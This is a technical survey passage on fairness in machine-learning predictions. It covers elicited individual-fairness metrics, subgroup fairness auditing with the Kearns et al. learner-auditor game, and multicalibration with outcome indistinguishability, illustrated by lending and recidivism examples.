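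Judges could do even less and only object to unfair decisions when they see them. Jung and colleagues describe a model like this, proposed by Gillen and colleagues in 2018, in which an overseer identifies pairs of people whom the algorithm has treated unfairly but never states a distance between them. Gillen and colleagues' guarantee holds only if the overseer's objections exactly match a metric of a simple mathematical form. Jung and colleagues assume almost nothing about what their judges think, but they don't recover a metric from the answers.

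### What people said about defendants

Researchers have tested such questions on the COMPAS data since at least 2019. Jung and colleagues collected judgements from 43 people, who were not selected for being affected by such a tool, and trained models to respect each person's answers. The participants differed widely in what they thought was fair and in how much their demands conflicted with accurate prediction. Most of the conflict came from a small fraction of the demands.

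That last finding makes the task look more manageable, because a regulator could review one by one the few comparisons that reduce accuracy. But she should not simply drop them, because a judge's demand reduces accuracy when it contradicts a pattern in the data, and that pattern may be the injustice the judge wanted to correct.

*Elicited Adaptation* (Shah, 2026) treats who is similar and how large a gap in scores is acceptable as separate questions. In the first study, ten annotators judged 500 pairs of black defendants and 500 pairs of white defendants for similarity, using cards that left out race. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.549 for the black pairs and 0.512 for the white pairs. If "similar" and "not similar" were equally common answers, two annotators would have agreed about three times in four.

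Shah then fitted a metric to the majority answers and recruited 30 black and 30 white respondents through Prolific, an online service for finding research participants. Each respondent saw 200 pairs of defendants who were similar under the metric, with a risk score for each defendant, and said whether the gap between the scores was acceptable. One of Shah's two measures of each respondent's tolerance gave these results.

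| Respondents | Median tolerance | Range for the middle half | Gaps accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 3.5 points | 2 to 10 points | 42% |
| White | 6 points | 3.5 to 17.8 points | 50% |

The difference between the medians could be due to chance (p = 0.10). The differences within each panel are much larger. In both, a respondent at the 75th percentile would accept a gap about five times as large as one at the 25th. A regulator who recruited a few people from either community could therefore get very different standards depending on whom she picked.

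Enforcing the typical answers reduced accuracy only slightly. When Shah trained a model with a tolerance of 10 points for everyone, 22.1% of the sampled pairs broke the respondents' median tolerances (3.9 and 6.3 points on the other summary). Training with those tolerances reduced that share to 3.4% and lowered accuracy from 68.1% to 67.2%. But this comparison used somewhat different features from those the annotators had judged, so it does not show how much accuracy would be lost by enforcing their own idea of similarity.

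A model can also meet the tolerances without changing any decisions. Shah took the model trained with the 10-point tolerance and moved every score nine-tenths of the way towards 0.5, so that scores of 0.3 and 0.8 became 0.48 and 0.53. After this change, no sampled pair broke the tolerances, and accuracy stayed at 68.1% because every score remained on the same side of 0.5. The scores became much less informative, however. Their mean squared error was 0.244, close to the 0.25 that would result from giving everyone a score of 0.5. Respondents who worry about who goes to jail would therefore have to judge gaps in the chance of detention, not gaps in scores.

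Both of Shah's studies compare defendants only with others of the same race. Shah points out that such rules would allow a score of 0 for everyone in one community and 1 for everyone in the other. Dwork and colleagues thought that machine learning could supply many of the distances within a group, and that comparisons between groups, which Shah's respondents did not make, might need human insight.

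### Panels that disagree

When arbiters differ slightly over numbers, Ilvento suggests taking the smallest distance any of them gives. When they differ strongly, she wants them to talk, because one may know something about the applicants that the others don't, the records may be faulty, or society may have no settled view of who is similar. She says she would worry about any system in which the arbiters never disagreed, and she thinks people are more likely to reach agreement about specific cases than about hypothetical ones.

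Satisfying every panel at once can change scores far more than satisfying any one of them. Shah gives an example with four people whose scores are 0, 33, 67 and 100 (rounded to whole points). One panel considers persons 1 and 2 similar, and likewise persons 3 and 4, and allows similar people's scores to differ by at most 17 points. Another panel applies the same limit to persons 2 and 3 only.

| Person | Original score | Panel 1 satisfied | Panel 2 satisfied | Both satisfied |
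|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 25 |
| 2 | 33 | 25 | 42 | 42 |
| 3 | 67 | 75 | 58 | 58 |
| 4 | 100 | 92 | 100 | 75 |

Satisfying either panel alone moves nobody's score by more than about 8 points, but satisfying both requires moving someone's score by 25. Together, the panels' demands form a chain that limits the gap between the scores of persons 1 and 4, whom neither panel had called similar. Shah proves that with n people, the change needed to satisfy both panels can be as much as n − 1 times the larger of the changes needed to satisfy each one alone.

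Jung and colleagues avoid this by weighting each demand by the share of judges who make it. But if only 10% of a panel see that two applicants are alike, their demand gets a tenth of the weight of a unanimous one, which is a poor rule when only those judges know what the applicants' records leave out. Ilvento suggests that some arbiters might be included specifically for their knowledge of a particular group. She leaves the selection of arbiters to philosophy and public policy, but her scheme can keep a separate metric for each, so a regulator can add or remove an arbiter later without starting again.

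### Judges and their biases

Fleisher objects that human arbiters have biases they are not aware of, including biases about race and gender. Ilvento requires only that her arbiter be free of explicit bias. If the arbiter unconsciously underestimates how similar black applicants are to successful white applicants, the metric will place the two groups too far apart and so permit the lender to treat the black applicants worse. Eva agrees, and warns that using such judgements uncritically would build the arbiters' biases into the definition of fairness.

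Adding more judges does not remove a bias they share, although Lahoti and colleagues note that combining many people's answers can reduce noise. If each judge has a 60% chance of making the same biased judgement, a majority of 11 independent judges will make it about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%. High agreement between judges is therefore no evidence that they are unbiased.

Shah's cards left out race, but other details on a file can reveal it. Hiding race also prevents an arbiter from making allowances for it, as a university must if it wants to correct for a biased admissions test. Ilvento accepts that sensitive information is often essential for judging fairness, and two years before Fleisher's paper she suggested a check that doesn't always hide it. The arbiter first says whether an applicant's race should affect a particular comparison. If she says no, other arbiters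 judge the same pair with race removed or changed, and a different answer suggests that race influenced her. Ilvento admits that the check is incomplete. It can catch an arbiter who fails to live up to her own standard, but not one whose standard is itself prejudiced.

*Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (2025) reports an experiment that randomly assigned participants to four versions of a task about the fairness of recidivism predictions. One version showed only four facts about each defendant's criminal history, and one of the other three showed race. Random assignment makes it possible to test whether seeing race changes people's judgements, but not whether it should. The researchers also paid bonuses for answers that matched common sense. This encourages care, but it may also lead participants to report what they expect others to think, which would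 hide some of the disagreement that a regulator needs to know about.

These checks answer part of Fleisher's objection. They give a regulator reason to treat arbiters' answers as evidence she can test and correct, and if the metric were public, outsiders could test it too. A lender's own staff also have unconscious biases, and nobody outside the firm can examine their judgements. But somebody still has to decide which influences on a judgement count as bias.

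Lahoti and colleagues try to avoid the most suspect comparisons, those between groups, by having judges rank men only against men and women only against women. The algorithm then treats people at the same level of each ranking as equally deserving, so the top tenth of women match the top tenth of men. This assumes that the two groups are equally deserving overall, which is the "we're all equal" assumption that Friedler and colleagues described. The method also leaves other biases in place, since a judge who ranks women may still put black women too low. Lahoti and colleagues would handle several protected attributes by combining them into one, so that black women have their own ranking. Each added attribute makes the rankings shorter, and a person who is alone in a group can't be ranked against anyone.

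## Equal error rates across many overlapping groups

An auditor without a similarity metric can still demand more than fairness between a few large groups by applying an ordinary group requirement, such as equal false positive rates, to thousands or millions of overlapping groups at once. Courts have hesitated to recognize overlapping groups. Hsu, Huang and Juba (2024), in *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness*, recall *DeGraffenreid v General Motors*, in which five black women sued over a seniority system that disadvantaged black women in particular. The court said they could sue as black people or as women, but not as black women, and the judge worried about a proliferation of protected classes.

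Kearns and colleagues accept the large number of groups and try to make it manageable. Their proposal, subgroup fairness, limits how far the error rate of any group that a simple rule can describe may be from the overall rate.

### Which groups count, and how much

The auditor starts with a list of protected attributes and a type of rule. Each rule of that type defines a group. One type is the conjunction, such as "female and over 40". Another is the linear threshold, which includes everyone whose weighted sum of attributes is above a cut-off. The auditor needs to know each person's protected attributes, decision and outcome. She doesn't need the other information the lender used, and may not know it exists.

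Linear thresholds cover far more groups than conjunctions, but they can be hard to interpret. In *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026) searched census data on travel times for the group with the largest disparity. Among conjunctions this was white women, but among linear thresholds it was a group defined by a formula with 18 weights, which makes it hard to tell who belongs to it.

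As before, a group's gap in acceptance rates times its share of the population may be at most γ. For false positive rates, the multiplier is smaller because it counts only the group members who have the negative outcome, as a share of the whole population. In lending, these are the people who would default. Suppose γ is 0.005 and a quarter of each group would default.

| Group's share of applicants | Members who would default, as a share of all applicants | Largest permitted gap in acceptance rates | Largest permitted gap in false positive rates |
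|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 2.5 points | 10 points |
| 2% | 0.5% | 25 points | 100 points |

The condition on false positives gives the smaller group no protection at all, although it would contain 2,000 people if there were 100,000 applicants.

Gohar and Cheng (2023), in *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning*, object that weighting by group size may leave small groups unprotected even when they are treated very unfairly. They describe differential fairness as an alternative that limits the ratio between any two groups' rates, regardless of size. But it has to use a prior assumption to fill in missing data for tiny groups, and Němeček and colleagues note that this assumption determines the result when there are many attributes.

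### Why the worst group is hard to find

One of the census datasets that Němeček and colleagues used has 12 protected attributes, which define 56,008,799 conjunctions. The main difficulty is computing time rather than sample size, because each additional yes/no attribute roughly triples the number of groups to check.

The auditor can avoid checking the groups one by one by treating the search as a prediction problem. Suppose a lender accepts 500 of 1,000 applicants, but only 60 of the 200 in some group. The group's acceptance rate is 20 points below the overall rate, so the weighted gap is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The auditor then predicts the lender's decisions by guessing "refused" for members of the group and "accepted" for everyone else. She is right for 140 members and 440 of the other 800 applicants, or 58% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. When the lender accepts half of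 all applicants, the improvement over random guessing is always twice the weighted gap, so the group with the largest gap is also the one that best predicts the decisions. To find unfairness in false positive rates, the auditor does the same with only the people who would default.

Agnostic learning means finding the rule that best fits noisy labels, even if no rule fits them well. Kearns and colleagues proved that auditing is equivalent to a weak form of agnostic learning, in which the rule only has to beat guessing by a noticeable margin whenever some rule can. Under standard assumptions about computation, no algorithm can solve this weaker problem efficiently for every dataset, even when the rules are only conjunctions or linear thresholds.

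Such a proof might depend on contrived data, so Hsu and colleagues studied attributes that follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). Even then, if a widely used cryptographic assumption holds, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find an unfair linear-threshold group, or even to tell whether one exists. The proof constructs the decisions from a cryptographic problem, so that detecting the unfair group would also solve the problem. Hsu and colleagues did find an efficient approximate method for thresholds that split the population exactly in half. Huang and Juba (2026) have since proved, in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals*, that even these groups are hard to audit if the required precision increases with the number of attributes. The two results appear to be compatible, since the earlier method is guaranteed to be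 efficient only for a fixed precision.

These proofs rule out a method that always works, but one might still work on most real data. Regression, neural networks and other standard techniques regularly learn rules that are hard to learn in the worst case. Kearns and colleagues point out that their equivalence holds for each dataset separately, so a technique that can predict a lender's decisions from protected attributes can also find the groups the lender treats differently.

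If such a technique returns a group, an auditor can compute that group's rate and confirm the gap. But if it returns nothing, the lender may be fair or the search may have missed something. Hsu and colleagues note that linear regression, which Kearns and colleagues used in their experiments, offers no guarantee even in principle.

### The game between learner and auditor

Kearns and colleagues train a fair classifier by simulating a game between two programs. The learner chooses classifiers to keep errors and penalties low. The auditor looks for the group with the largest weighted gap and sets the penalties.

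In the first round, the learner picks the most accurate classifier it can find, ignoring fairness. The auditor then searches for the worst-treated group. If that group's weighted gap exceeds γ, the auditor puts its entire penalty on the group, and otherwise it imposes none. In each later round, the learner picks the classifier that does best on errors and the average of all past penalties combined. The auditor then responds to an even mixture of all the classifiers so far, which may lead it to a different group.

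A penalty changes how much particular mistakes count. Suppose a group contains a fifth of the people who would default, its false positive rate is too high, and the average penalty on it is 5. Wrongly approving one of its members now counts 1 + 5 × (1 − 0.2) = 5 times as much as an ordinary mistake. Wrongly approving someone outside the group has a weight of 1 − 5 × 0.2 = 0. The learner can therefore close the gap by making fewer bad loans inside the group or more bad loans outside it, and either change satisfies the fairness condition.

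The game's result is the whole mixture of classifiers, because a single classifier may overcorrect. Suppose the overall false positive rate is always 20%, but a group's rate is 30% under one classifier and 10% under the next. Each classifier is unfair to somebody, but an even mixture of the two gives the group the overall rate of 20%. To use the mixture, the lender draws a classifier at random for each applicant. If it drew one classifier for everybody, the whole group could get the 30% rate.

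Kearns and colleagues prove that a version of this game, with random noise in the learner's choices, gets close to the most accurate fair mixture in a polynomial number of rounds. The proof assumes that both programs solve their problems perfectly, which the hardness result shows is not always possible. The number of rounds can also be very large, about 105 million by their formula for 1,994 records, a precision of 0.05 and 95% confidence. In their experiments they used the simpler version without noise, which is guaranteed to converge only in the limit.

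### The 2018 experiments

Kearns and colleagues first tried the game on Communities and Crime, a dataset that combines 1990 census and police records with 1995 crime figures for 1,994 American communities. The task was to predict from 122 features whether a community was among the 30% with the most violent crime. A false positive was a community that the classifier wrongly labelled high-crime. The auditor searched all linear thresholds over 18 protected attributes, mostly the population shares and incomes of different racial groups and the racial make-up of the local police.

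A classifier that always predicted low crime would have been wrong 30% of the time. The most accurate mixtures had an error of about 12% and an unfairness (the largest weighted gap the auditor could find) of 0.025. The fairest mixtures had an error of about 21%, and the auditor found no unfairness in them. Most runs had roughly settled after 8,000 rounds.

*An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) was a larger follow-up that used four datasets. It also tested whether equalising false positive rates for only one attribute at a time would also produce fairness on the finer groups.

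| Dataset | Records | Protected attributes | Training on many groups | Unfairness after training on single attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | 18 | Unfairness fell from 0.026 to under 0.005; error rose from 12% to 16% | Much higher |
| Law School | 2,053 | 4 | Error rose steadily as unfairness fell | About the same |
| Adult (income) | 2,021 | 3 | No convergence after about 180,000 rounds, but some useful mixtures | Much higher |
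| Student | 396 | 5 | Unfairness fell to 0; error rose by 2 points | At least 0.002, with error up by over 3 points |

In the Communities and Crime dataset, an unfairness of 0.026 means the gap in error rates can be as large as 26 percentage points for a group whose low-crime members make up a tenth of all communities. At an unfairness of 0.005, the gap for that group is at most 5 points. On three of the four datasets, fairness for single attributes did not produce fairness for combinations of those attributes.

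The reported unfairness is only a lower limit, since the auditor might have missed a worse group. To look for missed groups, Kearns and colleagues ran the game on Communities and Crime with two protected attributes, the percentages of white and black residents, and checked 400 groups directly. At the start, 61% of these groups had an unfairness above 0.02, and mostly white communities had the higher false positive rate. By the seventh round the bias had reversed, and by the thirteenth it had switched back. After 1,301 rounds the largest unfairness in any of the 400 groups was below 0.0028. This is good evidence that the auditor was effective with two attributes, but 18 attributes allow far more possible groups.

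All of these figures come from the training data. This matters most for small gaps. If the 1,994 communities were a random sample and a group's false positives made up 2% of them, the margin of error on that share alone would be about 0.006, more than the unfairness that remained after training. The experiments showed that the game could remove measured unfairness from a dataset with a moderate loss of accuracy, but they did not test whether the fairness would carry over to new cases.

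### What later tests found

The code from the 2018 experiments, GerryFair, is still available to practitioners. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of fact sheets on bias-reduction methods, lists it as part of the open-source toolkit AIF360. Other researchers have used it as a benchmark, sometimes with changes. *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (2023), for example, added an option to search for bias in one chosen direction, because the original code uses a rule of thumb to determine which direction is worse.

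Němeček and colleagues compared GerryFair's auditor with their own method, which uses mixed-integer optimisation, on five datasets from the 2018 census survey of California. Mixed-integer optimisation searches for the best solution to a problem with yes/no choices and can sometimes prove that no better one exists. Given samples of 50,000 people and up to 10,000 seconds, their method consistently found linear-threshold groups with notably higher unfairness than those GerryFair found. GerryFair could therefore pass a classifier that exceeds the chosen tolerance for unfairness.

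The comparison somewhat favours the newer method because it sometimes started from GerryFair's answer and then looked for a worse group. But if it finds an unfair group that GerryFair missed, GerryFair's pass is still wrong, however the group was found. The newer method is less reliable when it finds no unfair group. On linear thresholds, it often ran out of time before proving that its answer was the worst group, and Hsu and colleagues warn that commercial solvers can wrongly report that no solution exists.

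Němeček and colleagues also trained classifiers with their method and tested them on new data, which the 2018 experiments had not done. With conjunctions as the groups, unfairness on the new data was slightly above the tolerance, but mostly less than 1.5 times the tolerance. With linear thresholds, it usually stayed within the tolerance. On one dataset, GerryFair's classifier exceeded the tolerance even on its training data. The newer method never had to impose the condition on more than 47 groups in a run, although some datasets had millions of groups. Once a classifier met the condition for the groups it treated worst, it usually met it for the rest too.

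These results support the idea behind the 2018 game, that a program can enforce fairness across a vast number of groups by correcting a few at a time. They also show that the original auditor's failure to find unfairness is weak evidence of fairness.

### When groups carry different risks

Equal error rates might be the wrong requirement, even if an auditor could enforce them perfectly. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, note that statistical parity, equal error rates and calibration cannot all hold when groups differ in how often the outcome occurs. A lender that wants equal error rates may then have to treat two people differently even though they are equally likely to repay.

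Suppose a lender knows every applicant's chance of repaying, which is 0.8 for strong applicants and 0.2 for weak ones. The lender approves all the strong applicants and refuses all the weak ones.

| | Strong applicants | Weak applicants | Would default | Defaulters approved | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 80 | 20 | 32 | 16 | 50% |
| Group 2 | 20 | 80 | 68 | 4 | 6% |

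The lender treats applicants with equal chances of repaying equally, but the two groups' false positive rates are 44 points apart. The overall false positive rate is 20%, so the weighted gap for group 1 is 0.16 × 0.3 = 0.048, almost ten times a tolerance of 0.005. To raise group 2's rate to group 1's 50%, the lender would have to approve nearly half of group 2's weak applicants while refusing every weak applicant in group 1. Treating weak applicants so differently would violate individual fairness if the similarity metric were the difference in people's chances of repaying.

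The problem gets worse with many groups, because the auditor looks for the group whose error rate differs most from the average, with the difference weighted by group size. In a large collection, that may be a group with unusually high or low risk.

A defender of equal error rates can reply that people should not bear more of a tool's mistakes because of the group they belong to. When a court uses risk scores, a defendant who will not reoffend is more likely to be labelled high-risk if many others in his group do reoffend. He has no control over that, and a better tool might have told him apart from them. With perfect predictions, both groups' false positive rates would be zero, so a large gap also shows where better information would help most. The reply is strongest when a mistake does serious harm and the difference in risk results from injustice. It is weaker when the recorded outcomes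 are biased, because the false positive rate is calculated from those records. If police arrest members of one group more readily, some of them will be recorded as reoffenders for things that people in other groups did without being arrested, and equalising error rates would not correct for that.

Kearns and colleagues leave the balance between error and unfairness to policymakers and the people affected, and their game works equally well with acceptance rates or false negative rates. But an auditor cannot tell from any of these rates whether group 1 has more false positives because the lender overestimates its members or because more of them are strong applicants. To find out, she has to compare the lender's scores with how often the group's members repay.

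## Calibrated predictions on many overlapping groups

A lender's scores are calibrated if they match repayment rates. Suppose the lender with strong and weak applicants uses each applicant's chance of repaying as the score. In both groups, 80% of applicants who score 0.8 and 20% of those who score 0.2 repay. The scores are therefore calibrated in both groups, even though the groups' false positive rates differ by 44 percentage points.

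A lender can also be calibrated on a large group and still treat some of its members badly. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine a lender that expects little profit from a disadvantaged community, so it makes no effort to learn which members would repay and gives them all the same low score. If that score is the community's average chance of repaying, the lender is perfectly calibrated on the community but turns away its good borrowers.

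Multicalibration requires approximate calibration on every group in a class C. The groups can overlap, and they need not involve race, gender or any other sensitive attribute. For example, C might contain every group that can be defined with four attributes, or every group that a small decision tree can pick out. If one of these groups is the community's good borrowers, the lender must score them accurately.

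Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use genetic testing to explain why they prefer multicalibration to equal error rates. Tay-Sachs disease is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population. A testing company that equalised error rates might have to lower its estimates for Ashkenazi customers despite their higher risk. A company that looked only at ancestry would give every Ashkenazi customer the same estimate. Multicalibration requires the company to look for differences in risk within both populations, even if the Ashkenazi customers then have more false positives.

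### Multicalibration and multiaccuracy

Let f(x) be person x's score, p*(x) the benchmark probability, and α the tolerance. A predictor is multiaccurate if, for every group S in C,

|average of f(x) over S − average of p*(x) over S| ≤ α.

It is multicalibrated if, for every group S in C and every score v,

|v − average of p*(x) over the members of S who score v| ≤ α.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues let the second condition fail for up to a share α of each group, so that a score held by only two or three people doesn't determine whether the predictions pass. Nobody can observe p* for a single person, but the average outcome in a large set of people is close to their average p*.

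Multiaccuracy is a weaker condition than multicalibration. Suppose everyone in a group has a 50% chance of repaying, and a lender gives half of them a score of 1 and the other half a score of 0. The scores are multiaccurate on this group because their average is right, but they differ between people who have the same chance of repaying. They are not calibrated, because only half of the people with a score of 1 repay. Dwork, Lee and colleagues (2023) use a population of two people with this pattern to prove that the two conditions differ, in *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back*.

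Höltgen and Williamson (2023) point out in *On the Richness of Calibration* that the name "multiaccuracy" is somewhat misleading. If half of every group repays, a lender could predict a repayment probability of 0 for everyone who will repay and 1 for everyone who will default, and the predictions would still be multiaccurate even though each one is as wrong as possible.

### How the algorithm corrects scores

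Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm starts by giving everyone a score of 0.5. Then, within each group in C, it checks sets of people who have nearly the same score. If a set's average outcome differs from its average score by more than the tolerance, the algorithm shifts all the scores in the set by the difference. It skips sets that make up too little of their group, keeps every score between 0 and 1, and stops after a full pass through C with no corrections.

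Suppose a group has 100 applicants and the tolerance is 0.05. p* averages 0.8 for the 25 who have held the same job for years and is 0.4 for the other 75, so the average over the whole group is 0.5. A lender that predicts 0.5 for everyone is therefore calibrated on the group, and if C contains only that group, the algorithm has nothing to correct.

If we add the 25 to C, the algorithm moves them from 0.5 to 0.8, because their average p* is 0.3 above their score. This exposes an error in the larger group, because only the 75 still have a score of 0.5, and their average p* is 0.4. The algorithm then moves them to 0.4 without needing a separate group for them in C.

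| Step | Score of the 25 | Score of the 75 | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| First correction | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Second correction | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |

The last column is the sum of squared differences between each person's score and the average p* of their subgroup. At the start it is 25 × 0.3² + 75 × 0.1² = 3.0.

An algorithm that enforces only multiaccuracy would take a less direct route. After the first correction, the average score in the whole group is 0.575, which is 0.075 too high, so the algorithm would lower everyone's score by 0.075, including the 25 scores it had just corrected. It would then have to raise those 25 back to 0.8. The other scores would stay at 0.425, and the whole group's average would be within the tolerance.

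The corrections cannot go on for ever, because each one reduces the total squared distance between the scores and p*. Suppose the scores of n people are too low by δ on average. Raising one person's score by δ reduces that person's squared distance by

(p* − f)² − (p* − f − δ)² = 2δ(p* − f) − δ².

For some people this is negative, since their scores were already too high. But over all n people the differences p* − f add up to nδ, so the total falls by 2nδ² − nδ² = nδ². The two corrections in the table reduce the total by 25 × 0.3² = 2.25 and 75 × 0.1² = 0.75. Roth and colleagues' procedure for reconciling two models stops for the same reason.

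In a population of N people, the total starts at N/4 or less, because no probability is more than 0.5 away from 0.5. If every group in C contains at least a fraction γ of the population and the algorithm measures averages exactly, it needs at most 1/(4α²γ) corrections for multiaccuracy. For multicalibration with scores sorted into intervals of width α, the limit is 1/(4α⁴γ), because the algorithm may have to correct much smaller sets of people. When α and γ are both 0.1, the limits are 250 and 25,000.

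Neither limit depends on the number of groups in C. The finished model is a starting score plus a list of corrections, so it can be fairly short even if C contains billions of groups.

### People whom no group separates

The 25 applicants with steady jobs have an average p* of 0.8. Suppose 20 of them have a 90% chance of repaying and the other 5 have a 40% chance. The average is still (20 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.4)/25 = 0.8. A complicated pattern in their bank records separates the 20 from the 5, but no group in C captures it, so the algorithm gives all 25 a score of 0.8 and stops.

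The total squared error relative to each person's own p* falls from 4.0 to 1.75 and then to 1.0. The remaining 1.0 is 20 × 0.1² + 5 × 0.4², and the algorithm can't reduce it with the groups it has. If the lender approves only applicants who score at least 0.85, it will reject all 20 strong applicants because the algorithm can't tell them apart from the 5 weak ones.

Splitting the group of 100 helped the 25 as a set, but the strong applicants among them still receive an average that includes weaker ones, which is the original problem of the disadvantaged community on a smaller scale. Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration*, describe the result as a partition of the population into classes, with everyone in a class given the same score. No test in C can distinguish the people in a class from people whose chance of the outcome is exactly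 that score. With a tolerance of ε, on the order of 1/ε classes are enough, however varied the population is.

### How much data it takes

The algorithm has to estimate averages from a sample of past outcomes. The groups in C are fixed in advance, but the sets that the algorithm corrects depend on scores it has already changed. If it reused the same records for every correction, it could end up fitting chance patterns in that sample. It could avoid this by drawing fresh records for each correction, which would take on the order of log|C|/(α⁶γ⁶) records in total, where |C| is the number of groups.

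Hébert-Johnson and colleagues reduce the cost with differential privacy, a way of answering questions about a dataset so that no single record has much effect on the answers. The algorithm submits its current average for a set of people. If the average is close to the true one, it learns only that, and otherwise it receives a slightly noisy estimate. Because the answers reveal so little about particular records, the algorithm can safely reuse them. The requirement falls to the order of

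log|C| / (α^5.5 γ^1.5).

When α and γ are both 0.1, this is 10 million times log|C|, compared with a trillion times log|C| for fresh records. The number of groups matters much less. For the 3.5 billion groups that twenty yes/no attributes can define, log|C| is about 22, which gives 220 million records if we ignore constants.

Checking scores that someone else has produced takes less data. Shabat and colleagues consider only scores that at least a share ψ of a group receives. To measure every calibration error of a single fixed predictor to within ε, they need a sample of the order of 1/(ε²γψ) times a logarithm of the number of groups. If ε, γ and ψ are all 0.1, that is 10,000 times the logarithm.

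*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) first determined the best possible rate for learning multicalibrated scores, up to logarithmic factors, for a slightly different measure of error. This measure is the gap between score and outcome, averaged over all the scores in a group and multiplied by the group's share of the population. The learner must keep it below ε for every group.

| Task | Order of records needed | If ε = 0.01 |
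|---|---|---|
| Calibration with no groups | 1/ε² | 10,000 |
| Multicalibration, best possible | 1/ε³ | 1 million |
| Multicalibration, original algorithm | 1/ε⁷ | 100 trillion |

A lender with no groups to consider needs only to estimate the overall repayment rate and predict it for everyone. With a small, fixed number of groups, the lender needs little more data than this as ε shrinks, because it can estimate the average for each combination of memberships. Ten groups, for example, have at most 1,024 combinations. The data required grows at the higher rate of 1/ε³ when the number of groups may grow as ε shrinks, even very slowly.

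The proof that no method can do better uses a population in which p* rises along a single scale, with many people at each position. It constructs a small collection of groups such that any multicalibrated predictor must be close to p* all along the scale. In this case, a guarantee about groups does force the lender to distinguish finely between people, but only because the groups fit the pattern in p* and each position has enough people to measure.

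The method with the best rate gives randomised scores, so two applicants with identical files may receive different ones. The Lipschitz condition permits this because both applicants have the same chance of receiving each score. A lender that wants identical files to receive identical scores needs a deterministic method, and the best rate *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* lists for those is still the original algorithm's 1/ε⁷.

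### Small groups and hard searches

Multicalibration protects small groups poorly, much as subgroup fairness does. The original version leaves out any group smaller than a fraction γ of the population. The newer measure includes every group but weights each group's error by its size, so a group smaller than a fraction ε of the population has no protection.

Many small errors can add up. Dwork, Lee and colleagues construct an example, which we illustrate with 10,000 applicants. There are 100 possible scores, from 0.01 to 1, with 100 applicants at each. Of the applicants who score 0.30, 30 are certain to repay and 70 are certain to default, and the other scores follow the same pattern. C contains one group for each score, made up of the applicants with that score who are certain to repay.

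No group contains more than 1% of the population, so by the researchers' size-weighted measure the scores are multicalibrated to within 0.005. But the groups together contain 5,050 people, all certain to repay, whose scores average 0.67. Dwork, Lee and colleagues define a stronger condition, strict multicalibration, which takes the error for the worst-treated group at each score and averages it over the scores. By that measure the error is about 0.33.

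The other main constraint is computing time, which grows in proportion to the number of groups in C because the algorithm checks them one at a time. As with Kearns and colleagues' auditor, a faster search is possible exactly when there is a fast program for weak agnostic learning.

To use such a program, the algorithm takes everyone with nearly the same score and labels each person with the difference between that score and the outcome. If the scores are too high in some group, membership in that group helps to predict the labels. The learning program then returns a rule that also helps to predict them, and the algorithm uses that rule to correct the scores. The rule doesn't have to match any group in C, because any correction that brings the scores closer to p* is progress.

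Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also prove the converse. They show how to turn any method for producing multicalibrated scores into a weak agnostic learner, essentially by predicting "yes" for people with high scores and "no" for people with low ones. Multicalibration is therefore at least as hard as weak agnostic learning. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, its worst-case running time grows at least as fast as some fixed power of the number of groups.

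Accuracy is not among the costs, at least in principle. A lender can take any existing model, add to C the sets of people to whom the model gives similar scores, and run the algorithm. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that the result has a mean squared error at most 6α above the original model's, and that large changes to the scores make them more accurate. The guarantee is loose unless α is very small, since at α = 0.01 it allows an extra error of 0.06, when a score of 0.5 for everyone is never off by more than 0.25. But it does show that multicalibration and accuracy pull in the same direction, whereas equal error rates can require a lender to make more mistakes. (How much multicalibration improves real models is a separate question.)

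### What a calibrated score means for one person

The 5 weak applicants and the 20 strong ones all have a score of 0.8, which is nobody's actual chance of repaying. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) explains what such a score can mean. It uses the scores to generate an imaginary outcome for each person, which is "yes" with a probability equal to that person's score. The scores are good if nobody can tell the imaginary outcomes from the real ones.

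More precisely, a test A takes a person's file and an outcome and answers 0 or 1. A predictor satisfies outcome indistinguishability for a class of tests if, for every test in the class,

|Pr[A answers 1 on a real outcome] − Pr[A answers 1 on an imaginary outcome]| ≤ ε.

If the lender gives all 100 applicants a score of 0.5, a simple test can distinguish real outcomes from imaginary ones. The test outputs 1 if the applicant is one of the 25 with steady jobs and repays. On average, it outputs 1 for 20 of the 100 applicants with real outcomes, but for only 12.5 with imaginary ones. After the algorithm raises the scores of those 25 to 0.8, the average is 20 in both cases. A test that could recognise the 5 weak applicants would still distinguish the two, but the class contains no such test.

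Dwork, Kim and colleagues define four levels that differ in how much the tester may see. They imagine a medical board that audits a program that predicts whether patients will survive for five years.

| Level | What the board sees |
|---|---|
| No access | Patients' files and outcomes |
| Sample access | Also the program's prediction for each of these patients |
| Oracle access | Also its prediction for any other patient the board asks about |
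| Code access | The program itself |

The first level is equivalent to multiaccuracy and the second to multicalibration, for closely related classes of tests and groups. Without seeing the predictions, the board can check only whether the right share of each group survives. It needs the predictions to also check the survival rate among patients with a given score.

The equivalence gives each person's score a meaning only relative to a class of tests. Suppose half the population is certain to repay and half is certain to default, but no efficient computation can tell which half anyone belongs to. A score of 0.5 for everyone is then wrong for every person, but no efficient test can detect the error. This resembles the example of the worlds with random and predetermined rain, except that the weather records did not contain the answer, while a person's file could contain it in a form that nobody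 can decode in a reasonable time.

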